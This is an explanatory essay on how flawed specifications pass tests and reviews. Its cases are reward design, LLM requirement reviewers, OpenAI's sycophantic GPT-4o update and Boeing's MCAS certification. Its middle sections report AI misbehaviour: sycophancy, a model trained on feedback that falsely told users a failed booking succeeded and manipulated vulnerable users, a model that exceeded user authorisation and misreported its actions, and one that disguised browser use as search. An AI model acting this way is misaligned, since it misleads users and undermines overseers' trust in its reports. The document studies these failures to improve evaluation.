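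The participants had an hour to choose a training algorithm, its settings and a reward. The reward was four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and it had to work wherever the food and water were. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have encoded the goal exactly, and any of the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of the participants added to this reward, usually to guide the agent towards drinking or away from hunger.

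Of the 30 submitted rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had written a reward that failed to encode the task, even though they knew the goal.

One participant's reward shows how this happened:

| State of the agent | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
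| Hungry only | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

Under this reward, the best strategy is to stand at the water and drink forever. A reader can miss this because each number looks reasonable by itself. Being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and an agent that isn't thirsty is at least ready to eat.

A rough calculation shows why. An agent that stays at the water is always hungry but thirsty on only about one step in ten, so it earns around 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 per step. If the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids, even a successful trip earns less than staying hungry at the water. The agent earns 2.7 on the way there, about 10 while eating, and −9 on the thirsty walk back, for a total of about 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. On 61% of trips, it will become thirsty before it reaches the food and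 have to turn back without eating.

According to Booth and colleagues, 83% of participants set their numbers by ranking how good each state was, as this one did. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, although the algorithm maximises the total. The participants checked whether each number made sense on its own, much as a reader of requirements checks one sentence at a time, but the fault was in how the numbers worked together.

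The researchers also looked for *overfitting*, meaning here that a reward is tuned to one algorithm or its settings and works worse with others. They trained new agents with every reward that a participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted a participant as overfitting if, with at least one algorithm, a rejected reward beat the submitted one by a margin of 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 attempts, or four steps per attempt. Of the 22 participants they could assess, 15 (68%) had overfitted. With one of the algorithms, one participant's rejected reward kept the agent fed for about 28 of an attempt's 200 steps, while the submitted reward kept it fed for less than one.

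The 68% is less worrying than it looks. The researchers had told participants they would judge each reward together with the participant's own algorithm and settings, and offered a $10 bonus for the best ten results, so tuning a reward to that combination was a sensible way to win. The 53% is harder to excuse, because those rewards favoured the wrong behaviour in some layouts regardless of the algorithm. Training an agent could easily fail to reveal this, since each new agent got one random layout and the problem might appear only in others. Participants accepted a reward because a test went well, and companies approve much larger systems the same way.

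Most of the participants were students working quickly on a toy problem. People designing a reward for a real product would have more time, but their job would be much harder because they rarely have an exact measure of success to compare their reward with.

### Language models as reviewers

Language models are a cheap source of extra reviewers. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 13 requirements for a robotic device that moves a weight on the International Space Station. Each model reviewed the requirements 100 times, judging them by criteria from a systems engineering handbook, such as whether each was unambiguous, complete, correct and necessary. Three of the researchers, two of them with decades of experience, had already reviewed the requirements by the same criteria and agreed on about 30 issues.

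| Model | Release | Issues found (median) | False alarms, as a share of points without an issue (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 30% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 33% | 11% |

In a typical run, Claude Opus 4.7 found about 10 of the 30 real issues and raised about 10 false alarms, so about half of the issues it reported were not real. A false alarm rate of only 11% produced this many because there were nearly three times as many points without an issue as points with one. The share of real issues it found ranged from 13% to 50% across runs.

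The models did better on a second set of requirements, which students with no training in systems engineering had written in 20 minutes. GPT-5 found 61% of the issues in that set, and 97% of its flags were correct. Models find obvious faults more easily, but a team that writes its requirements carefully will have mostly subtle ones.

Detection also depended on the type of issue. Claude Opus 4.7 typically found half of the ambiguous requirements, which a reader can often recognise from the wording. It did far worse on correctness issues, where a requirement doesn't accurately reflect the need behind it. The rates that Shefa and colleagues report imply that there were nine of these and that no run found more than one. The model had a description of the project and of how the device would be used, but it rarely identified requirements that didn't match them.

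They also report that the model missed every unnecessary requirement in all 100 runs. Their figures imply that there was only one to find, so this is weaker evidence than it appears. The result still shows that running the same model again is a poor substitute for adding an independent reviewer, because if a model has no chance of finding an issue, the formula gives zero for any number of runs.

Newer models may do better at this task, though GPT-5.5's results show that they don't always. The study used a plain prompt without examples, so a more careful setup might find more defects. But the study covered only the requirements the model was given and did not test whether it could notice that a whole requirement was missing.

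Pairing a person with the model doesn't automatically solve the problem. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) asked 34 computer engineering students to inspect the requirements for two video games, one with ChatGPT's help and one without. Half used ChatGPT in the first session and the other half in the second, a week later. The students looked for nine types of flaw, which included vague pronouns and contradictory numbers but not missing requirements.

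The students scored about 8% lower with ChatGPT on a measure that combines how many flaws they found with how many of their flags were right, and they didn't save any time. The uncertainty ranges for the two conditions overlap, so the harm may be smaller or absent, but the experiment showed no sign of a benefit. Students who started without ChatGPT improved by about 12% between sessions, compared with about 7% for those who started with it, perhaps because they learned more by doing the first inspection themselves. The students were beginners using models from spring 2025, so an experienced reviewer with a current model might benefit more.

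Some of the false alarms in such studies may be real defects that people missed. *Demystifying Feature Requests* (2025) describes a test on requests from users of open-source software, some of which lacked information that developers would need. A model flagged 26 requests as incomplete that human annotators had labelled complete. When the researchers looked again, they found the model's objections reasonable and thought the annotators might have overlooked some details. The model often raised privacy and other matters that users find hard to put into words. The researchers may have been too easily persuaded, since almost any short request leaves something out. Still, a study that treats the experts' list as the right answer will count any defect they missed as a false alarm when a model flags it.

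The clearest figures on whether models and people miss the same things come from a neighbouring field, usability inspection, in which reviewers look for problems in a user interface. In *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025), people and models missed many different problems, and using both helped more than using either alone. ChatGPT and Gemini together found only 46% of the problems that human inspectors had found, but they found 55 that no inspector had seen. Inspectors alone found 57% of all the known problems, and inspectors combined with Gemini found 84%, with only a small increase in false alarms.

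However, the "known problems" are only those that somebody found. The percentages imply that the inspectors found 72 problems and the two models found 88, with 33 in common, so the models found about 46% of the inspectors' problems. If the models were equally likely to find a problem whether or not the inspectors had found it, their 88 would also be about 46% of all the problems. The total would then be about 192, including about 65 that neither group found. If people and models tend to overlook the same problems, the number that nobody found is higher.

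## When evaluations and user metrics approve a defect

By running the system and measuring its behaviour, developers can catch some of what readers miss, but only if they measure the behaviour that has gone wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after the new version had done well in evaluations and in a trial with real users. Three days after finishing the release, OpenAI began to withdraw it because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of honest advice.

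### How OpenAI approved the update

OpenAI tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates the result, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The April version combined changes to how the model used feedback, fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial alone, including one that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

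The combined model then went through four kinds of checks. One was an *A/B test*, in which a small group of users gets the new version and the developer compares their reactions with everyone else's.

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on fixed sets of prompts covering maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
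| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm that a malicious user could do, plus answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing, or "vibe checks" | Experienced model designers' sense of how the model behaves | Some testers felt it was slightly off |

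None of the formal evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but the release process did not yet include their work.

Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the staff discussed the problem without recording it as a test result.

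OpenAI launched the update because users in the trial had responded well. Four employees said these users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, and complaints started immediately. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

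The rollback only partly solved the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was also sycophantic, because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote at the time that the "last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. An A/B test compares a new version with the current one, so it can't reveal a fault that both share.

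### Why the checks agreed

OpenAI's Model Spec, a document of principles for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The defect entered when the company turned those principles into rewards, and its tests had the same gap. Rewards and tests can easily share a gap because the people who write them work from the same idea of what a good model is like. If nobody on the project is thinking about flattery, nobody will penalise it or test for it. OpenAI's main reward signal had been keeping sycophancy down, but nobody measured sycophancy before a launch, so no score changed when that signal lost influence.

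The A/B test had a different weakness. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, then used thumbs-up ratings to help decide whether the model was good. A high score showed that the training had worked, but not that users were getting better advice.

Users tend to approve of flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers and trusted the model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to feel that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to think its advice was the most useful.

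Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured both accuracy and user approval for versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different system prompts. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the version instructed to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. Nearly 400 people then used the assistants to discuss policy or get feedback on emails. They rated the accurate version as significantly less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Their ratings of the version with no special instructions and the sycophantic versions did not differ significantly.

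A developer relying on those ratings would have rejected the most accurate version and had no warning about the worst one. Users may not have lost much in these tasks, though, because the final emails were about equally good whichever assistant people had used, and policy opinions don't have right answers the way the accuracy test did.

Average approval can also hide deception, or harm to a small group of users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded when its booking tool had failed, because they couldn't see the error and rated the false answer higher. In another, only 2% of the users were easily influenced. The model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful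 habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and the manipulative models often scored no worse than before training. A test meant to detect a type of bad behaviour can therefore still miss it. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the results show that this failure can happen but not how often it does.

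### What a passed test shows

Suppose 20 of every 100 updates have a certain kind of defect, and a test suite catches 80% of these defects and never fails a sound update. Four defective updates pass along with the 80 sound ones, so an update that passes has a 4 in 84 chance of being defective, or about 5%.

If the suite never measures the behaviour in question, all 100 updates pass, and the chance that an approved update is defective stays at 20%. Adding a second suite with the same gap changes nothing, because all 100 pass again. A second suite would be much more useful if the first caught 80% of the defects and the second caught 80% of those the first missed. Fewer than one defective update would then remain among the 81 or so that passed, or roughly 1%.

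More generally, let p be the chance of a defect before the test, a the chance that a defective update passes, and b the chance that a sound one does. After a pass,

chance of a defect = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

This is lower than p only if a is smaller than b. When users like the defect, a can be larger than b, so good results should make the developer *more* worried. The same formula applies to any evidence, including a tester's unease. The figures below are invented, and each row starts from a 20% chance.

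| Evidence | How often a defective update produces it | How often a sound update produces it | Chance of a defect afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes tests that catch 80% of such defects | 20% | 100% | 5% |
| Passes tests that never measure the behaviour | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Wins an A/B test with users who enjoy the defect | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Makes expert testers uneasy | 60% | 20% | 43% |

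### Stopping a release on an impression

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison argued that OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling its hands-on testers on the basis of automated evaluations and A/B tests. But he was writing after the rollback, and the decision was harder beforehand. Even in the table's last row, the update is more likely to be sound than defective.

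How much the testers' unease should have counted depends on how often they felt uneasy about sound updates, and OpenAI's account does not include that rate. If they felt uneasy about 50% of sound updates instead of 20%, their unease would raise the chance of a defect only from 20% to about 23%.

Blocking a release also has drawbacks. Users have to wait for real improvements, and the April version was one of a handful that had scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. If the testers can't describe what is wrong, engineers don't know what to fix or when they have fixed it. Users' tastes also differ. When OpenAI later replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5, some users found the new model colder and felt they had lost a friend. A few testers with a veto could impose their own preferences on everyone, and it would be hard to tell whether they had.

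At a 43% chance of a defect, holding the update back is worthwhile if releasing a bad one would do more than about 1.3 times as much damage as delaying a good one. A delay of a week or two easily meets that condition for a product with 500 million weekly users, the figure given in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. An indefinite veto is harder to justify. The best response to the testers' unease was probably a short delay to find out what they had noticed.

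### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat problems with personality, deception and similar behavior as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models before launch, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

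OpenAI has started measuring sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 on an offline sycophancy test and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

But OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in GPT-5's training. If the grader that produced this score missed subtle flattery, the model could learn to flatter subtly, and a test with a similar grader would miss it too. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, raises this worry but accepts that subtler sycophancy is a large improvement in the short term.

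Outside tests support the claim of progress, but not the claim that the problem is solved. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT was less sycophantic and pushed back more with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, but with GPT-5 it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The paper also compared its October results for GPT-5, accessed through OpenAI's API, with August results from the same test and found that the model's behaviour had completely reversed.

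OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced evaluations for emotional reliance and for mental health, the latter covering signs of delusion or mania. These tests weren't available when the August version of GPT-5 went to users. On a scale where 1 is best, that version later scored 0.507 on emotional reliance and 0.273 on mental health, while an updated version from October scored 0.976 and 0.926. OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low scores don't represent ordinary conversations.

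OpenAI acted on its promise to block launches over behaviour in September 2026, when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as reported in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within what users had authorised and one about reporting its own actions, according to Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Those results made this an easier case than the one in April 2025, when the numbers looked good and only the testers objected.

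The commercial pressure also remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and circulated a goal to raise daily active users by 5% by year's end. OpenAI's spokesperson told them that the company tracks whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Daily return was also one of the measures on which the sycophantic update had done best.

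### Later cases at Anthropic

Anthropic has had similar trouble with its coding agent, Claude Code. In April 2026 it added an instruction to keep answers short, after several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. A broader set of evaluations later included one that showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after releasing it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* also describes a change in March that made the model think less by default to respond faster. This time the evaluations detected a slight loss of intelligence, but Anthropic judged the extra speed worth it. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change a month later. A more sensitive test wouldn't have helped, because Anthropic had already detected a loss and misjudged the trade-off.

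Evaluations can miss implementation errors too. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse. In the worst hour, one of them sent 16% of the requests for one model to the wrong servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that its evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

In both years, users started complaining well before Anthropic found the causes. They were right, but Anthropic could not have known that from the first few reports, because the complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic credits users who sent specific, reproducible examples with making the fixes possible. It now plans to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on a broad set of evaluations, and to release changes gradually if they might make the model less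 capable.

### Turning an impression into a test

A tester who thinks a model feels off can save the conversations that gave that impression, describe what a better reply would have been, and then find a comparison that isolates the fault. Naveed and Fain used several published tests that do this for sycophancy. In one, the model assesses the same piece of work several times, varying only whether the user claims to have written it or to like it. If the assessment is kinder when the user claims to be the author, the model is flattering the user, and testers can see this without deciding how kind the right assessment would be. In another, the model receives the same conflict described from each person's side, and testers count how often it tells both that they are in the right.

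Engineers can test the old and new versions to see whether a behaviour has become more common. OpenAI did something similar when it checked a researcher's hunch about goblins by counting how often the word appeared.

The test also has to resemble real use. *FIGS* (2026) examined eight models in longer conversations and found that 94% of sycophantic failures came after the first reply, so a single-question test would miss most of them.

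A test for one fault can encourage the opposite one, so *FIGS* also includes scenarios in which the user deserves support and a cold reply counts as a failure. When a prompt told the models to prioritise accuracy, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate for sycophancy fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, but its failure rate on the support scenarios rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sycophancy rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, and the failure rate on the support scenarios rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A team that measured only sycophancy would have seen a large improvement in both models.

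All of these tests require someone to suspect a particular fault first. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to look for faults that nobody has listed. OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who permit this use, removes identifying details and the old model's last reply, and has the new model write its own. Automated auditors then search the new replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. The situations come from users, so they don't depend on what the test writers thought of.

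OpenAI tried the method on about 1.3 million conversations. When applied to past releases, it would have revealed before launch that GPT-5.1 was using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. OpenAI also used it to predict how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 known kinds of misbehaviour, and registered the predictions before the release. Across all the releases studied, a typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst were off by a factor of about 10.

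The method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. It also replaces only one reply per conversation, so the earlier replies still come from the old model. A new model that became more flattering in response to its own flattery might therefore look better in the simulation than in use, although in early experiments OpenAI found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns. The auditors must also recognise bad replies, and a grader that favours praise as users do could approve the same flattery that they did.

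## How a flawed specification passes a regulator

OpenAI could decide for itself when GPT-4o was ready, but a government authority has to certify a new airliner before it carries passengers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on the two planes. In both crashes, a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading.

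MCAS followed fixed rules that engineers had written, not learned ones, and an unusually detailed record of its approval is public. Specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities wrote the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, draws on Boeing's internal emails. It is much harsher in tone, but the two reports agree on most of the facts below.

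### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and they sit higher and further forward. This made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow in tight turns and close to a stall, where the wings lose lift. The FAA (2020) explains in *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* that Boeing chose to correct this with software called MCAS. When a sensor reported a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up.

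The first version of MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX was for sharp turns at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing's programme leaders approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

The larger limit made sense because the stabiliser has less effect at low speed and has to move further to do the same job. Boeing considered high speed the critical case and concluded that its existing safety assessment still held. But the stabiliser stays where MCAS leaves it, so if the aircraft then dives and speeds up, a setting made at low speed has a much stronger effect.

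### One sensor

The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. MCAS used only one of them on each flight, so one false reading was enough to set it off. These sensors are exposed. Bloomberg counted at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which birds or ground equipment damaged an angle-of-attack sensor on a US aircraft, a figure cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

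Boeing had already built a more cautious version of MCAS for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker. It took data from two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the control column. The 737 MAX version could act again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it.

Every 737 MAX was supposed to have a warning that the two sensors disagreed. Because of an implementation error, the warning worked only if the airline had bought an optional display, so more than 80% of the fleet lacked it. Boeing identified the error in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. Unlike this error, the reliance on one sensor was part of Boeing's specification.

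Boeing's engineers questioned the design before certification. In December 2015 one of them asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. In June 2016 another asked what would happen if the data were faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Attendees at a meeting a week later concluded that no redesign was necessary. The objection that the flaw was obvious only in hindsight is therefore weak here.

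### Four seconds to respond

Boeing accepted the risk of a false MCAS activation because it expected pilots to handle it as a *runaway stabiliser*, a known fault with a standard procedure. It assumed that they would respond correctly within four seconds, taking one to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

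The table shows how far one false activation would move the stabiliser, calculated from the published limits and assuming both versions moved it at that rate.

| Pilot stops the movement after | First version (limit 0.6°) | Revised version (limit 2.5°) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.5° | 0.5° |
| 4 seconds | 0.6° | 1.1° |
| 10 seconds | 0.6° | 2.5° |

The first version reached its limit in just over two seconds, before the pilot was expected to do anything, so a slow response couldn't make a single activation any larger. In the revised version, the movement was limited to 1.1 degrees only if the pilot responded promptly, so the redesign made the aircraft's safety depend much more on how quickly the pilot reacted.

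The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test flights, which tells test pilots to wait that long before correcting a fault they know is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies showing that these times describe ordinary pilots. The three-second reaction time dates back decades, to when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study found that working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

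A false angle-of-attack reading can also distract pilots by setting off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and by producing false speed and altitude readings. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had not included this combination, so they could not show how long a pilot would need to recognise the stabiliser problem among the other warnings.

In a Boeing simulator test in 2012, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a runaway stabiliser and found the outcome "catastrophic". An engineer then asked whether Boeing should assume that some pilots would be too slow. Boeing repeated the result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA, and no rule specifically required Boeing to do so.

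At its normal rate, MCAS would move the stabiliser 2.7 degrees in ten seconds, so the simulated stabiliser probably moved well past the first version's 0.6-degree limit. The test might therefore have looked unrealistically severe in 2012, but by 2016 a single activation could move the stabiliser almost as far, though only at lower speeds.

Boeing also assumed that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would restore the stabiliser's position each time. On the Indonesian flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times. In investigators' simulator tests, two uncorrected activations made the control column too heavy to move.

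### The hazard class and the assumption behind it

Aircraft engineers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how unlikely the failure has to be and how much protection the design needs. A single fault must never be able to cause a catastrophic failure.

Boeing tested false activations during sharp turns and rated them hazardous, assuming that trained pilots working together would recognise the problem in time. According to the NTSB, it gave false activations in ordinary flight the lower rating of major. A response time of more than 10 seconds would have made the rating catastrophic, and Boeing could not then have relied on one sensor.

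The hazard rating therefore depended on the assumption that pilots would respond in four seconds. If that assumption was false, the rating was too low, and so was the level of protection Boeing derived from it. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the defect was in D, the domain assumptions. Boeing's written requirements were reasonable. One was that MCAS must not interfere with recovery from a dive, but the software could meet that requirement only if pilots behaved as Boeing expected.

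Boeing's probability calculation weakened the protection further. A hazardous failure may happen at most about once in ten million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Boeing multiplied the probability of an MCAS failure by the probability that the aircraft would be in an unusual part of its flight range at the time:

P(failure) × P(unusual flight conditions) ≤ 10⁻⁷

The calculation used 10⁻³ for the second probability, so a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ would be low enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 10⁻³ came from guidance on choosing test flights and was not meant for this purpose. The calculation also makes sense only if a false activation is much less dangerous in ordinary flight, but both aircraft crashed within minutes of take-off without having made any unusual manoeuvre.

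### The assessment that Boeing did not reopen

Boeing's safety assessment covered revision C of the MCAS requirements, in which MCAS operated only at high speed. Revision D extended it to low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after revision C.

Boeing should have reopened the *functional hazard assessment* first. In this analysis, engineers ask what happens if a function fails and rate the result, so it depended directly on the four-second assumption. Once MCAS could move the stabiliser four times as far, and soon after take-off, Boeing needed to reassess how much time a pilot would have and what else would be happening in the cockpit. A new rating would then have required changes to the wider system safety assessment.

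Boeing's record-keeping made this easy to overlook. The company stored its assumptions in internal memos called coordination sheets, separately from its requirements database. An engineer who changed a requirement got no prompt to check the assumptions behind it.

Boeing missed the problem in a second analysis, of how failures combine, for a different reason. It had examined only the worst case for the angle-of-attack sensors, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. It had already rated this case as catastrophic, so it saw no need to update the analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS had made a single false reading dangerous, and a single false reading is far more likely than two simultaneous faults.

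The FAA's rules for modified aircraft left the same gap. Its Changed Product Rule requires the maker of a new version of an existing aircraft to reassess the parts that have changed and the areas those changes affect. The sensors on the 737 MAX were the same as on the 737 NG, so they needed no reassessment, even though a false reading could now move the stabiliser.

### What the FAA saw and what it delegated

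The FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check parts of a new aircraft on its behalf, an arrangement called *delegation*. Boeing's organisation for this had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

At first the FAA kept control of the two safety assessments that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated approval of it to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected a version of the other because some information needed correcting, and gave Boeing authority to approve the corrected version. It certified the aircraft two months later.

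The documents that the FAA did receive gave a poor picture of MCAS. Boeing had spread the description over several documents, many of them updated from the 737 NG. The FAA got only a summary of the functional hazard assessment, and too late to influence the design. The details, including important assumptions, were in Boeing's coordination sheets. Boeing also never updated the certification plans to describe the low-speed version. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that FAA engineers could not have learned from these documents which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Without that information, and with little direct involvement, they could not assess MCAS independently.

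Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It says it told the FAA about the function many times, called it new, and explained that it now worked at low speeds. FAA staff also observed the expanded version during test flights. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepts that Boeing provided some of this information, but it also found the record of a 2013 meeting where employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system, which also adjusts the stabiliser.

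On the day Boeing's leaders approved the redesign of MCAS, a Boeing pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove the system from the pilots' manual, saying that it operated far outside normal flight. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot did.

### Whether delegation caused the failure

The Joint Authorities Technical Review criticized the FAA for knowing too little about MCAS to oversee it, not for delegation itself. Most aviation authorities delegate, partly because manufacturers have expertise that a regulator lacks. With adequate oversight, the reviewers wrote, "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety". They believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

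There are reasons to doubt this. The four-second figure came from the FAA's own guidance, so an FAA engineer might have accepted it without question. After the first crash, the FAA knew that MCAS was a likely factor and issued an emergency order requiring crews to follow a revised runaway-stabiliser procedure. The order was meant to be temporary, but it still relied on pilots recognising the problem and acting in time, and the second aircraft crashed four months later. Another reviewer adds less when everyone shares the same false assumption, as with the inspection teams that had all taken the same course.

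Full information would still have improved the FAA's chances of catching the flaw. An engineer who knew about both the single sensor and the 10-second test result would have had good reason to question the hazard rating. The FAA uses *issue papers* to settle difficult certification questions with a manufacturer. It wrote 88 for the 737 MAX, but none was specifically about MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that one on MCAS would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the control column.

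The FAA was mainly checking compliance with regulations. In a draft review after the first crash, its staff found gaps in what Boeing had told them but no rule violations. Checking compliance is a form of verification, and it can't reveal a danger that the regulations don't cover.

### The repair

The redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and doesn't act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can activate only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it stops while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column.

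The FAA also required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safety must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. This was better than assuming a more realistic reaction time for pilots, because it removed the assumption. It also exposed another weakness, a very unlikely computer fault that could move the stabiliser and would have required a quick response from the pilots. Boeing therefore added a monitor to detect the fault and stop the movement.

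This time the FAA delegated none of the compliance findings for the MCAS changes. More than 40 of its staff spent over 60,000 hours on the review, far more than a regulator could spend on every function of every aircraft. It also appointed a group of specialists who had not worked on the original certification, partly to challenge Boeing's assumptions. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) lists 11 tasks that the group wanted finished before the aircraft flew passengers again, and all 11 were complete by November 2020. Four of the group's eight longer-term recommendations were still open, including one to help busy pilots prioritise a warning about conflicting airspeeds.

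### Certification reforms since 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew, including the ways it can fail. For critical features, the FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates compliance findings or the review of a safety assessment. Both provisions would have applied to MCAS. The Act also directed the FAA to work with foreign authorities on how they certify modified versions of older aircraft.

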